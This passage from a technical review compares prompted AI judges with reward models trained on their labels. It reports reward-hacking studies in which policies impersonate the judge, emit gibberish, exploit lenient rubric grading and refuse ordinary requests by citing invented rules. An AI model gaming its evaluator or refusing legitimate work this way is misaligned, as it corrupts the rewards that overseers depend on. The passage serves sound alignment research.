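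$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0},$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers accepted, and $\text{FPR}_0$ is its value before training. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, the rate went from about 27% to 86%, so $h$ reached about 0.8. It passed 0.3 after about 17 steps of 64 answers each, or some 1,100 answers. The fastest combination took 13 steps to pass 0.3 and the slowest 49, a nearly fourfold difference between prompted judges on the same task.

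Policies tended to fool their judge less when the judge was better at telling correct from incorrect solutions at the start. A standard measure of this ability is the AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between AUC and the final value of $h$ was −0.69. The correlation between AUC and the time $h$ took to pass 0.3 had the expected sign, but 12 combinations were too few to establish it.

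A judge's size did not reliably predict how much policies would exploit it. In each of three model families, policies exploited the larger judge less, but among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters the final $h$ ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo. Exploitation also did not always start more slowly when the judge had a larger advantage over the policy. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger advantage over the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger policy, but $h$ passed 0.3 about 2.6 times sooner with the 3-billion-parameter judge.

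These were small judges that gave verdicts without reasoning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used much stronger models at Google DeepMind. The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge wrote out an assessment of each solution to a hard mathematics problem, again without seeing the correct answer. It judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favorable verdicts.

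This time training improved the policy at first. Its accuracy on the problems started slightly below the judge's own 66.7% and peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained on the correct answers. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less informative, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when verdicts are no better than chance.

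The policy learned to insert commentary in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic, to sound authoritative, and to declare problems flawed. About 90% of its answers contained impersonation 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60% mark. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Averaging eight verdicts did not prevent any of this, presumably because the judge's errors were systematic.

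Two variations made the hacking faster. In one, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. In the other, the judge chose the better of two solutions. The researchers had hoped this would make a wrong solution easier to spot, but the judge gave other qualities more weight than correctness. Adding a trained critic to argue against each solution kept the judge's verdicts informative for much longer and raised peak accuracy to 74.7%.

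The exploits also worked on new problems. When the judge provided the reward, the policy's reward was nearly as high on new problems as on its training problems. The gap was much larger when the reward was actual correctness. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each question. Yue and Vance's finding that patterned errors spread from grader to policy is consistent with this explanation.

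A prompted judge isn't always exploited this quickly. Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no sign of exploitation in 100 training steps with a 27-billion-parameter judge, though the policy they trained was far smaller than the judge.

### Which errors the policy finds first

An error in the reward can't affect training until the policy writes an answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this observation into a prediction. Suppose the starting policy produces a certain kind of worthless answer with probability $p$, and the judge accepts that kind with probability FPR. With $N$ answers per training step, the expected number of rewards for it is

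$$E = N \times p \times \text{FPR},$$

which Lyu and colleagues call its exposure. With 256 answers per step, a kind that makes up 4% of answers and fools the judge 61% of the time has an exposure of about 6.2.

They tested this on mathematics problems, using judges that could see the correct answer. The worthless answers came from 14 known families, such as stray symbols and empty assurances that the answer is right. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never wrote these on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the experimenters planted them in its fine-tuning data at different rates. The policy then exploited at least one family in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first family it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That family was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in two.

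Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. Across the runs, doubling the exposure roughly halved the time before exploitation started. A family had usually received between 234 and 804 rewards by that point. At 6.2 rewards per step, 400 rewards take about 65 steps, or fewer if the policy starts writing such answers more often.

Exploitation began only on problems that the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. Most answers to these problems fail, so under GRPO an accepted worthless answer gets an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. In two runs, the experimenters used a rule to block the family of exploits that had dominated earlier, but this delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps before the policy found another family.

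The experimenters planted known tricks, so the result doesn't show how often a policy would discover them by itself. In the three runs without planted answers, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. But the same reasoning may explain why the policy exploited Wang's judges so soon. The small policy started out getting about three quarters of its training answers wrong, and the 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 27% of wrong answers. At those rates, the judge would accept about 13 wrong answers in each step of 64, without the policy having to discover anything unusual.

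The formula is the same for a judge and for a reward model trained on its labels. But if the reward model is trained on the starting policy's answers, its labels mostly cover common answers. On those, it should make errors about as often as the judge, or slightly more often. The errors it adds in copying the judge are more likely to be on rare answers, where exposure starts low. Exploitation of these added errors might therefore begin slowly and speed up later, but no one has tested this.

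### A judge before and after training

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing how fast a policy exploits a prompted judge and a trained one. It used language models as verifiers, which check a policy's final answer against the correct one. The prompted verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the trained verifier was the same model fine-tuned for the task. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers it recognized from 49% to 62% on a difficult test, and the answers it accepted were also more often correct. Each verifier supplied rewards for a 7-billion-parameter policy whenever a simple rule-based check had rejected an answer, and GPT-4o served as the gold standard.

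After about 450 steps, the trained verifier's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's, and the accuracy of the policy trained on them later collapsed. That policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or long stretches of gibberish. The prompted verifier's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's. Even before the collapse, the policy trained with the prompted verifier had a higher best average score on mathematics benchmarks, 57.3% against 55.6% with the trained verifier.

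Lyu and colleagues tested the same two verifiers against identical starting policies with planted tricks. On the hard problems, policies exploited the trained verifier in all three runs and the prompted verifier in one. Fine-tuning had made the trained verifier more accurate on ordinary answers (98% against 93%) but less accurate on strange ones. It accepted one type of empty answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the prompted verifier.

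This is suggestive, but the trained verifier differed from the prompted one in accuracy as well, because training on labelled examples had made it more accurate. Training also doesn't always make a verifier fragile. Huang and colleagues tested xVerify, which other researchers had trained to give a verdict without writing out its reasoning. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout the policy's training. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, no policy exploited a smaller version of xVerify.

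That result seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose copies without reasoning all failed. The task probably explains the difference. A verifier that is given the correct answer only has to check the response against it, and a model trained only for that check can ignore most of the text around the answer. A judge of essays has no such reference, so the policy has many more ways to exploit it. Luck may also have protected the prompted verifier. It accepted many worthless answers when tested directly, and Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find them.

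### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment appears to have directly compared how fast a policy exploits each reward. A direct comparison would require training the same starting policy twice with the same optimization, once on a prompted judge's scores and once on the scores of a reward model trained on that judge's labels. Both policies would then be scored at regular intervals against an independent gold standard. Lee and colleagues' summarization study comes closest, but people rated each policy at only one point in training.

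The times reported in separate studies don't show which reward is exploited faster, because the studies differ in more than the type of reward. Wang's policies fooled prompted judges within 13 to 49 steps, while the trained verifier in Huang and colleagues' experiment was exploited after about 450. But Wang's judges weren't given the correct answers, and Wang's learning rate was three times the one Liu and colleagues used. The studies also define the start of hacking differently. Even within Wang's study, changing the judge altered the speed almost fourfold.

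The studies show that using a judge directly does not prevent exploitation, because policies exploited prompted judges of every size Wang tried and a much stronger Gemini judge. They also show that the gap between a reward model and the judge it was trained to copy can grow very large during training, even when the two agreed closely at the start. Using the judge directly removes that gap and whatever damage it causes.

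How much this helps depends on which errors the policy reaches first. If the judge has flaws that the policy already triggers, as in Wang's experiments, a copy will probably inherit them, and both rewards should fail at about the same time. If the judge is sound and the copy is small, the copy should fail first. The OpenAI experiments illustrate only the second case, because their large reward model was sound by definition.

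To settle which reward is exploited faster when gpt-oss-120b is the judge, Liu and colleagues would also need to train policies directly on its scores and have people rate every policy's answers. Human ratings are necessary because gpt-oss-120b gives top marks for refusing to write an essay.

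## Changing the training goal by editing the judge's prompt

Developers sometimes change the training goal, for example because they want shorter answers or find that the policy has learned a bad habit. If the judge provides the reward directly, they rewrite its prompt, and the next scores reflect the new goal. If they use a reward model trained on the judge's labels, they must also have the judge relabel the stored pairs, train a new reward model and check that it has learned the new preference. Either way, the policy then needs more training.

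Relabeling with a language model takes much less work than relabeling with people, and the developer can reuse the stored answers if they include the kind the new goal calls for. If the new goal calls for 40-word answers and nearly all the stored ones are about 100 words long, the new reward model has to extrapolate to score the shorter ones, and the developer may need new answers as well as new labels. A prompted judge can score a 40-word answer as soon as the policy writes one.

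Both methods also require checking the judge again after its prompt is edited. The best judge in Lee and colleagues' study agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, but those people judged overall quality. The same judge could be much better or worse at following an instruction to prefer short summaries.

### Asking for shorter answers

Guo and colleagues tested how much changing the judge's prompt can change a policy. They trained three policies to give helpful answers, using online DPO with PaLM 2 L as the judge, and varied only the judge's instructions. In the first prompt, they told the judge to choose the more helpful and honest answer. In the second, they added that it should always prefer the shorter answer when two were similar in quality. In the third, they made brevity part of the main criterion, telling the judge to choose the most helpful, honest and shortest answer. Human raters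 then scored the policies' answers from 1 to 5.

| What the judge was told to prefer | Average length in tokens | Human quality score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | about 120 | 4.08 | 0.89 |
| Helpful and short | about 90 | 3.72 | 0.53 |
| Helpful and very short | about 40 | 3.26 | 0.07 |

The prompt edits controlled answer length well, but quality fell as answers got shorter. The policy with the shortest answers still scored above the starting model's 3.19, but it had lost nearly all the benefit of training.

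The drop in quality from the second prompt is surprising, since a tie-breaking rule should reduce quality only slightly. One possible reason is that the DPO loss gives a near-tie decided on length as much weight as a clear difference in quality. If many pairs are close, the tie-breaker becomes a large part of the training signal. The raters may also have exaggerated the drop, because people often prefer longer answers and nobody asked these raters to reward brevity.

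Guo and colleagues expect the same approach to work for goals such as impartiality, but they tested only length, which is unusually easy to check. They also didn't compare against distilled policies trained on stored pairs relabeled with the new prompts. So the experiment shows that editing the prompt can change a policy's behavior, but not that a direct reward reflects the edit more faithfully than a distilled one would.

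### Reward models that take the goal as an input

A conventional reward model has one goal built into its weights. Some researchers instead train reward models that read a written goal along with the answers, so a developer can redirect them without retraining. Sun, Shen and colleagues introduced these as "instructable reward models" in SALMON (2023). Yu, Zeng and colleagues point out in *RewardAnything* (2025) that the SALMON team didn't release the reward model or its training data, or systematically test the model on new instructions.

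Yu and colleagues ran such a test on their own reward model, RewardAnything. They wrote 200 principles, such as favoring clear language without jargon, and kept 50 of them out of training. To make the labels, they had several large language models score and rank lists of answers by how well each answer followed a given principle, then combined the rankings with an algorithm. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to reproduce the combined judgments on about 4,000 lists. RewardAnything is a distilled judge that reads a principle, writes out its reasoning and scores a whole list of answers at once.

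| Model | Pairs ranked correctly under the 50 new principles |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything, 8B | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 71.3% |
| Three conventional reward models | 63.0% to 71.4% |

The 8-billion-parameter model nearly matched GPT-4.1, but the test favors both. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the answer key. Two people then checked each ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept only the rankings that both accepted. RewardAnything learned from labels made in much the same way. The 50 principles were new to it, but they came from the same authors and covered the same five aspects of writing as the other 150.

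Much of the accuracy also doesn't come from following principles. One conventional reward model scored 71.4%, presumably because a good answer tends to look good under many principles. A version of RewardAnything that Yu and colleagues trained and tested without principles is a better baseline. It scored 67.4%, so having the principle added about 14 points. Without written reasoning, accuracy fell to 73.9%. Supervised training on the same data, which Yu and colleagues say resembles SALMON's method, gave only 62.3%, worse than Qwen3-8B without further training.

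A written principle can also counteract a known bias. Yu and colleagues told RewardAnything to put factual accuracy ahead of style and length, then tested it on the hard part of RM-Bench, which pairs a plain correct answer with a more polished wrong one. It chose correctly 84.4% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the untrained Qwen3-8B and 35% to 56% for conventional reward models. Yu and colleagues found that principles with clear priorities and structured rules generally worked best.

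In their one policy-training experiment, Yu and colleagues used a new principle that the policy should refuse harmful requests, avoid refusing safe ones, and make its refusals gentle by offering alternatives. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts with RewardAnything as the only reward. After training, the policy wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests. It still refused most unsafe ones, and offered a constructive alternative more often when it did. It did better than a policy trained the same way with a conventional reward model, but that reward model hadn't been trained to follow a written goal. Yu and colleagues didn't run the fairer test of giving the same principle to a prompted judge.

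### How much the wording matters

Even when the goal stays the same, the prompt's wording affects the judge's verdicts. Lee and colleagues tried 11 prompts for labeling pairs with PaLM 2 L. The plain prompts asked which answer was better, while the detailed ones gave fuller rating instructions. Some versions also asked for written reasoning or included worked examples. The table shows agreement with human preferences for eight of the 11 prompts.

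| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Plain, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Plain, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, eight examples | 69.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
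| Detailed, with reasoning and two examples | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

Most changes moved agreement by only a point or two, close to the sampling error. But the prompt with eight examples cut agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%, even though it fitted within the judge's input limit. Lee and colleagues suspect that examples distract a judge that already understands the task. To check whether they had just chosen a bad example, they added ten different examples to the plain prompt, one at a time, and the best only matched the result with no examples. Adding examples to clarify a goal seems harmless, so a developer who doesn't measure the effect could easily make this mistake.

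Two prompts with similar agreement rates can also differ greatly, because the judge may make mistakes on different pairs with each prompt. Lee and colleagues trained policies on labels from two of these prompts and found that small differences in agreement can matter too.

Those results concern labels for a reward model. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tested prompt changes with the judge used directly as the reward. The researchers trained policies of about 1.5 billion parameters to answer medical and scientific questions, and the judge, either Qwen2.5-3B or gpt-oss-20b, checked each answer against a list of criteria. They changed only the format of the judge's task, then had gpt-oss-120b grade the trained policies. Most changes moved the grade by less than two points out of 100, and the largest change moved it by 4.4.

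A change to the judge's prompt can improve the trained policy even if it makes the judge less accurate. With gpt-oss-20b, ratings from 0 to 10 were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, but they produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, probably because they caused fewer ties.

The researchers made another change only to save computing power. They asked about all the criteria in one call instead of asking about each separately. The criteria stayed the same, but the smaller judge applied them more leniently, especially those early or in the middle of the list.

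### Repairing a prompt after the policy finds a loophole

Editing the judge's prompt can fix a simple problem. In Guo and colleagues' early runs, the policy started adding an imaginary reply in which the user thanked it for its help. They edited the prompt so that the judge would treat any answer that continued the conversation this way as unhelpful, and the behavior stopped. A developer using a reward model trained on the judge's labels would have had to relabel the data, and the stored answers might have contained few examples of this behavior.

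Editing the prompt did not help Liu and colleagues against the policies that learned to refuse ordinary requests by citing invented rules. Their prompt for the judge, gpt-oss-120b, already contained rules and special markers against manipulation, which they had added after seeing similar answers in preliminary runs. When the new trick appeared, they changed the prompt's format, content and structure to target it, and put further rules in the system prompt, which a model should give priority. The judge still failed to detect the trick, even though OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss-120b to resist instructions hidden in the text it reads.

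They tested the new prompts on answers from a finished policy and didn't retrain a policy against them. A repaired prompt might work better from the start of training, before the policy has had hundreds of steps to learn to exploit the judge, but the policy could then adapt to the new prompt. The failure shows that a judge's behavior depends on more than its instructions. The answers contained made-up rules, and gpt-oss-120b accepted those over the rules its developers had written.

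Rewriting the criteria may do little even when no policy is being optimized against the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes six versions of a prompt for rating code from 1 to 5. The first matched the reference ratings exactly on 25 of 54 codebases. Four revisions added stricter definitions, score limits for known defects and extra checking steps, and matched on 23 to 25. Asking for the reasons before the score, with no change to the criteria, raised the count to 28. That is only three more than the first version, and engineers supplied just 15 of the reference ratings. A model calibrated to their scores supplied the rest.

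In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, by contrast, the best policies usually came from judges that gave the verdict before the critique. This order scored highest or tied for highest in all eight comparisons with the 3-billion-parameter judge, but in only four of eight with gpt-oss-20b. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write a poor critique and then give a verdict to match it. Neither order is a safe default for every judge. Wahi used a much stronger model and a broader question, which may explain the different result.

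### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

A developer can also have a second language model edit the judge's prompt and keep whichever version agrees best with reference labels. In an early prototype of Wahi's, the editing model replaced all the scoring criteria with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing usable ratings, so the software filled in a 3 each time. The original judge had been too generous, and a constant 3 was closer to the human average, so the average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92. The system adopted the prompt without criteria, and only a human review caught the mistake.

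A prompt can also fit its test cases too closely. Wahi reports a prompt that matched 80% of the ratings on the 15 codebases used to tune it, but 51.9% on the full set of 54. If the 15 were part of that set, the prompt matched about 41% on the other 39.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* suggests that good instructions are hard to find without labels. In its 2025 experiments, principles a judge wrote for itself barely improved its rewards. Principles that had already led to correct verdicts did 1.5 to 4 points better, but selecting them required knowing the correct verdicts. Prompt editing therefore still needs trusted labels, though it may need far fewer than training a reward model does.

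### Catching an unintended change of goal

With a distilled reward, a developer who edits the judge's prompt can inspect the new labels and test the new reward model before using it to train the policy. When the judge itself provides the reward, the edit can affect the policy at the next training step. A judge hosted by another company can also change without a prompt edit. Lee and colleagues warn that their results may not be exactly reproducible because Google could change the PaLM 2 models it offered online. Such a change would not affect a reward model already trained on the judge's labels.

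An edit to the judge's prompt can change the training goal without changing the judge's measured accuracy. Suppose an edit reverses 6% of the judge's verdicts, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same, but if most of the reversals favor longer answers, the policy will learn to write longer ones. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) warns of edits to a judge's criteria that pass benchmark checks but shift its preferences outside the benchmark.

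It is safer to run the old and new prompts on the same recent answers from the policy and read the cases where the verdicts differ. If the edit asks only for brevity, a verdict that switches to a less accurate answer is a warning. Running several wordings of the same instruction would also show how much the verdicts depend on phrasing. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) introduces a benchmark for measuring this kind of sensitivity. These checks take much less time than relabeling a dataset and training a new reward model, so a developer who runs them after every edit keeps most of the advantage of a prompted judge.

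## Experiments with rubrics and written reasoning as the reward

A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain, which sets a separate goal for each question, whereas editing a judge's prompt changes the goal for every question. Developers normally use rubrics with a judge used directly as the reward, because the scorer has to read the rubric, and a conventional reward model reads only the question and the answer.

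### From a list of criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. The writing model, GPT-4o or OpenAI's o3-mini, saw each question with a reference answer and produced an average of 7.5 criteria. It sorted them into four categories. An essential criterion was worth 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. A pitfall, meaning a common mistake, was worth 0.9, which an answer earned by avoiding the mistake. During training, a judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the share of the total weight that the answer earned:

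$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

One of the questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast is risky. Suppose one answer recommends 150 mEq over four hours and explains why a partial dose is safer, while another works through the formula, cites the patient's blood values and recommends all 780.

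| Criterion | Weight | Safe answer | Full-dose answer, strict judge | Full-dose answer, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains why to correct only partly | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation, then the adjusted safe dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
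| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Notes severe acidosis that calls for caution | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 5.3 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Reward | | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

The two judges disagree on two criteria, each with two requirements. The full-dose answer meets only one requirement of each, and a judge that counts this as meeting the criterion ranks that dangerous answer first. Gunjal and colleagues told the writing model that an answer missing an essential criterion is invalid, but a weighted sum doesn't enforce this.

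They also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, so that the judge weighed the criteria itself. This version gave their best results overall.

### Rubrics against a single overall score

Gunjal and colleagues measured what a rubric adds by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They trained on about 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, and tested the policies on 1,000 others. In every run in the table, the judge gave a single score from 1 to 10, and the runs differed only in the material the judge received.

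| What the judge read besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The rubric written from a reference answer raised the score by 12 points over a plain judgment and by 4.2 points over showing the judge the reference. A rubric written without one beat showing the judge the reference by only 0.3 points, which is well within chance on 1,000 conversations, although Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric significantly surpassed the reference-based score.

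A judge can benefit from a rubric even when no stronger model writes it. In a similar set of runs without reference answers, rubrics written by GPT-4o-mini, the same model as the judge, led to a score of 32.7%, and rubrics from the much smaller Qwen-7B led to 31.9%. Both scores are about eight points higher than with plain judgment. Apparently the judge does better when the criteria are set before it scores. However, a fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, did worse than question-specific rubrics.

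The advantage was smaller in training on the larger medical dataset, and it depended on the judge. Rubrics raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with Qwen-7B as the judge, but only from 24.9% to 25.0% with Qwen-14B. In the main experiments, the largest relative gains over a plain judgment were 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond figure is more trustworthy because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded the HealthBench answers against rubrics, so a policy that had learned to produce answers this judge rated highly would also have scored well on HealthBench.

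### Checklists against trained reward models

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics only with other uses of a prompted judge, but *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) included trained reward models in its comparison. The researchers had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read several answers of varying quality to an instruction and list the ways an answer could fail, with a weight from 0 to 100 for each. The same model then scored new answers on each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 scores per item. If a small program could check an item, such as whether a text contains a given word, they averaged in its result too.

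The weighted total determined which of two stored answers was labelled better, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on those pairs with DPO. Other policies were trained the same way on pairs labelled by two public reward models, Skywork-27B and ArmoRM-8B, or by the 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist.

| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
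|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge with checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |

Giving the judge a checklist raised the trained policy's scores by 3.4 to 8 points on each of the five benchmarks, with the same model, a nearly identical prompt and the same number of samples. Without the checklist, the policy scored lower on all five than it had before training. One example suggests why. The judge without a checklist gave 100 to both a correct Spanish translation of a greeting and a string of fragments in several languages. When it scored the checklist items instead, the correct translation averaged 95.2 and the fragments averaged 0.

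The title's claim about reward models is harder to defend. Checklists beat both reward models on the first three benchmarks, which test whether a model follows explicit constraints like those a checklist lists. On the two benchmarks of general requests, Skywork beat checklists by half a point on Arena-Hard and 8.6 points on AlpacaEval. The judge with a checklist was also less accurate than Skywork on RewardBench, so this is another case in which test accuracy did not predict the quality of the policy.

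Neither reward model was trained on the 72-billion-parameter judge's checklist scores, so the experiment doesn't measure how much is lost by replacing the judge with a model that imitates it. Gunjal and colleagues didn't test such a model either. Because the judge labelled stored pairs, the policy couldn't learn to exploit it over thousands of fresh answers. Even so, policies in early runs sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues then added an item with full weight to every checklist, requiring a direct response without off-topic material.

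### Reward models that write out their reasoning

A generative reward model generates its own reasoning rather than being given criteria in a rubric, and training reinforces the reasoning that leads to the right verdict. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained several versions of Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of answers with a known winner.

The simplest version wrote no reasoning and learned to put a high probability on the token for the winning answer. In the other versions, the model read each pair of answers, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. One version then learned to imitate only the reasoning that ended in the right verdict, a method called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). The most successful version trained with DPO on pairs that matched reasoning that led to the right verdict, as the better answer, with reasoning that led to the wrong verdict, as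 the worse one.

The table compares this version with a conventional reward model and the untrained judge. UltraFeedback contains general requests, and UltraInteract contains problems in mathematics, code and logic. The familiar pairs come from the same collection as the training data, and the unfamiliar pairs come from RewardBench.

| Model | UltraFeedback: familiar | UltraFeedback: unfamiliar | UltraInteract: familiar | UltraInteract: unfamiliar reasoning |
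|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, untrained | 67.8% | 77.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Conventional reward model | 73–74% | below 78.9% | about 94% | below 50% |
| Trained, verdict only | 73–74% | 78.9% | about 94% | 70.8% |
| Trained on its own reasoning with DPO | 73.9% | 81.9% | 90.2% | 87.2% |

The trained models were equally accurate on familiar general requests. On unfamiliar reasoning problems, the conventional reward model did worse than guessing, while the one trained on its own reasoning beat the untrained judge by more than 10 points. This is probably because a model trained only to output the winner can rely on any feature that separates winners from losers in its training pairs, including some that don't identify the better answer on unfamiliar problems, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning applies general knowledge to each new pair.

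Written reasoning was not enough by itself, though. When the judge was trained to imitate reasoning from another model that had been shown the correct verdict, its accuracy on familiar pairs was just as high, but it did worse on RewardBench than the untrained judge. Mahan and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to imitate another model's style of argument on familiar cases and then drop it on new ones. After training on UltraInteract, their best version also scored below the untrained judge on RewardBench pairs outside the reasoning category, with an accuracy of 75.0%, three points lower.

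They did not train any policies with these models. Better accuracy on unfamiliar prompts should make a reward model become outdated more slowly, but it may not prevent reward hacking, since Liu and colleagues' reasoning copies eventually rewarded invented rules.

The UltraFeedback labels came from a language model, so the models trained on them learned to imitate a language model's judgments, although Mahan and colleagues describe their goal as matching human judgments. Viswanathan and colleagues describe reward models like Skywork as learning from human preference data. The rubric judges in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments belong to neither group, because nobody trained them for the task.

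### Sampling more judgments

A model that writes its reasoning can judge the same pair many times and take a vote. In Mahan and colleagues' comparison, all the generative results are votes over 32 samples, while the conventional reward model used a single pass. Voting added 1.6 points on UltraFeedback and 3.8 on RewardBench, so a good part of the generative models' lead on unfamiliar pairs came from extra computation.

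Voting adds so little because it reinforces the verdict the model gives most often, whether or not that verdict is right. If each verdict on a pair is independent and has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 31 is right about 87% of the time, but if the chance is 40%, the majority is right only about 13% of the time. On close pairs, the losses where the model is usually wrong therefore partly cancel the gains where it is usually right.

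DeepSeek sought such gains for a general-purpose reward model in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, and Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, credit that paper with showing that accuracy grows with the computation spent on judging. Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, used different questions instead of repeating one. They trained a model to interpret people's behavior in video clips. For each pair of candidate answers, a frozen copy of the starting policy wrote small tests, such as whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words, and checked them against the clip. As the number of tests rose from 1 to 12, the combined verdict's accuracy rose from 54% to 69% on judging sentiment and from 56% to 66% on detecting humor. When 20–40% of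 the tests pointed to the wrong answer, the combined verdict was still right on about 86% of examples.

Having the judge evaluate each answer more times doesn't necessarily stop a policy from learning to exploit it. Kenton and colleagues' policy fooled a judge that reasoned and voted eight times on each answer.

### Marking errors that policies exploit

The lenient judge in the bicarbonate example makes the kind of mistake that training amplifies. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific rubrics with two judges, GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three much stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while gpt-oss-120b agreed with the panel on 92% of both. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had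 newly begun to credit and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel judged that the responses lacked most of what the policy was learning to get credit for. With gpt-oss-120b, the stronger judge, the share showed no upward trend, staying at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

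Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 criteria that judges had wrongly marked as met by the cause of the error. In 36% of cases, the judge had accepted part of a compound criterion. In 35%, it had filled in something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29%, it had accepted a point or passage that was related but didn't meet the criterion. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of causes was nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements would remove one common error, whichever judge a developer uses.

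GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments, so some of their measured gain may reflect the same errors. In Mahmoud and colleagues' HealthBench results, three quarters of the policy's improvement remained, which suggests that much of Gunjal and colleagues' gain was real.

### Planting a bias in the judge

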